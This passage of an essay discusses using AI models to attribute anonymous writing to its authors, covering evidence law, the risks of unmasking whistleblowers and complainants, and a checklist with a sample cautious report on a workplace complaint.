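Bellin would treat statements by AI as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but it has exceptions, so some AI statements would still be admissible. Furman's committee thought the rule probably didn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the source and nobody can cross-examine a program. That is a good reason to doubt that hearsay law covers AI now, but a weaker objection to extending it, because a court has more reason to be careful about admitting statements when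 nobody can question their source.

Neither proposal is law. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the new rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now close to shelving the project. In Ontario, a committee expected to finish the text of its civil rules on AI-generated evidence in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

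These rules govern trials, so a manager deciding whom to question doesn't have to apply them. But the company can check the answer early on more easily than a court can, because it has the rota and the old emails and can ask Dana.

### Whether to unmask anyone

For some people, a correct attribution is at least as harmful as a wrong one. Desai and colleagues mention reviewers who could face retaliation from authors whose papers they rejected, as well as whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. Journalists' sources face a similar danger if their own words appear in print. More accurate models would lead to fewer false accusations, but would put all these writers at greater risk.

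Anonymity can also make decisions fairer, since double-blind review should stop reviewers from favouring a paper because its author is famous. Gloire and Mitra warn that a reviewer can now get the name of a likely author within seconds, and argue that journals and conferences need to reconsider how they protect anonymity.

A model can do harm even if it only has to pick an author from a small group. A commenter on the Techdirt article imagined a professional who wants to describe anonymously how someone accused of impropriety behaved at a conference. Only fifty or a hundred people might have seen it.

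But anonymity also protects people who abuse it. Jamie Starbuck hid his wife's murder for years by writing as her, and the linguists who told their emails apart helped to expose him. Fraudsters and harassers also use false names. Even in the Orélien affair, French readers could judge the accusation better once they knew who had made it.

Piper thinks the argument is largely over: "Whatever goods anonymity ever offered us, we will have to do without them." She wants anonymous writers to know the risk, though she doesn't want them to disappear. Desai and colleagues published their results for a similar reason. They accept that some readers may copy the method, but it requires only a prompt and a public chatbot, and most people who write anonymously probably don't know that it works.

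Piper's conclusion may be too broad. Another Techdirt commenter noticed that, in the published examples, models often relied on the writer's usual subjects, so someone who uses a pseudonym to discuss subjects they never mention under their own name may be harder to identify. Models did need more text to identify Piper from her fiction than from her journalism. Many people have also published too little for a model to identify them.

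How the investigator uses the name also matters. A fraud investigator can treat it as a private lead and check it against bank records, so even an unreliable model may be useful. The *Sunday Times* similarly asked J. K. Rowling about Robert Galbraith before naming her. An employer who wants to punish a complainant may not bother to check, because suspicion is enough to move someone to a worse shift. This is a good reason to require much more evidence for publicly naming or disciplining someone than for making further inquiries.

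### What to include when reporting an attribution

Anyone who passes on an attribution should give the next person enough information to challenge it. A useful report would include:

- **The text:** its length, where it came from, and whether an editor or a chatbot may have changed it.
- **The method:** the exact model or program, the date, the settings and the full prompt, including any notes or account details the model could see.
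- **Every result:** all the names, refusals and stated confidences from every run and every program, including those that pointed to someone else.
- **The candidate pool:** who was on the list, who chose them, and how likely it is that the real author was missing.
- **The error rate:** how often the method names the wrong person on similar texts by similar people, or a plain statement that nobody knows.
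- **Other evidence:** anything that supports or contradicts the attribution without relying on the text, kept separate from the program's result.
- **The people involved:** who ran the test, what they stand to gain, and what the person named says about it.

If the company insisted on testing the warehouse complaint, an honest report might look like this:

> We gave Claude Fable 5.2 the 150-word complaint and the names of the ten people on the night shift, and asked five times who wrote it. The model named Dana three times, Marcus once and nobody once. We do not know how often it is wrong about texts like this. A former employee could have written the complaint, and a chatbot may have reworded it. Dana says she did not write it, and we have no other evidence that she did.

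A manager who read that would have no good reason to discipline Dana, or to repeat her name to anyone else.
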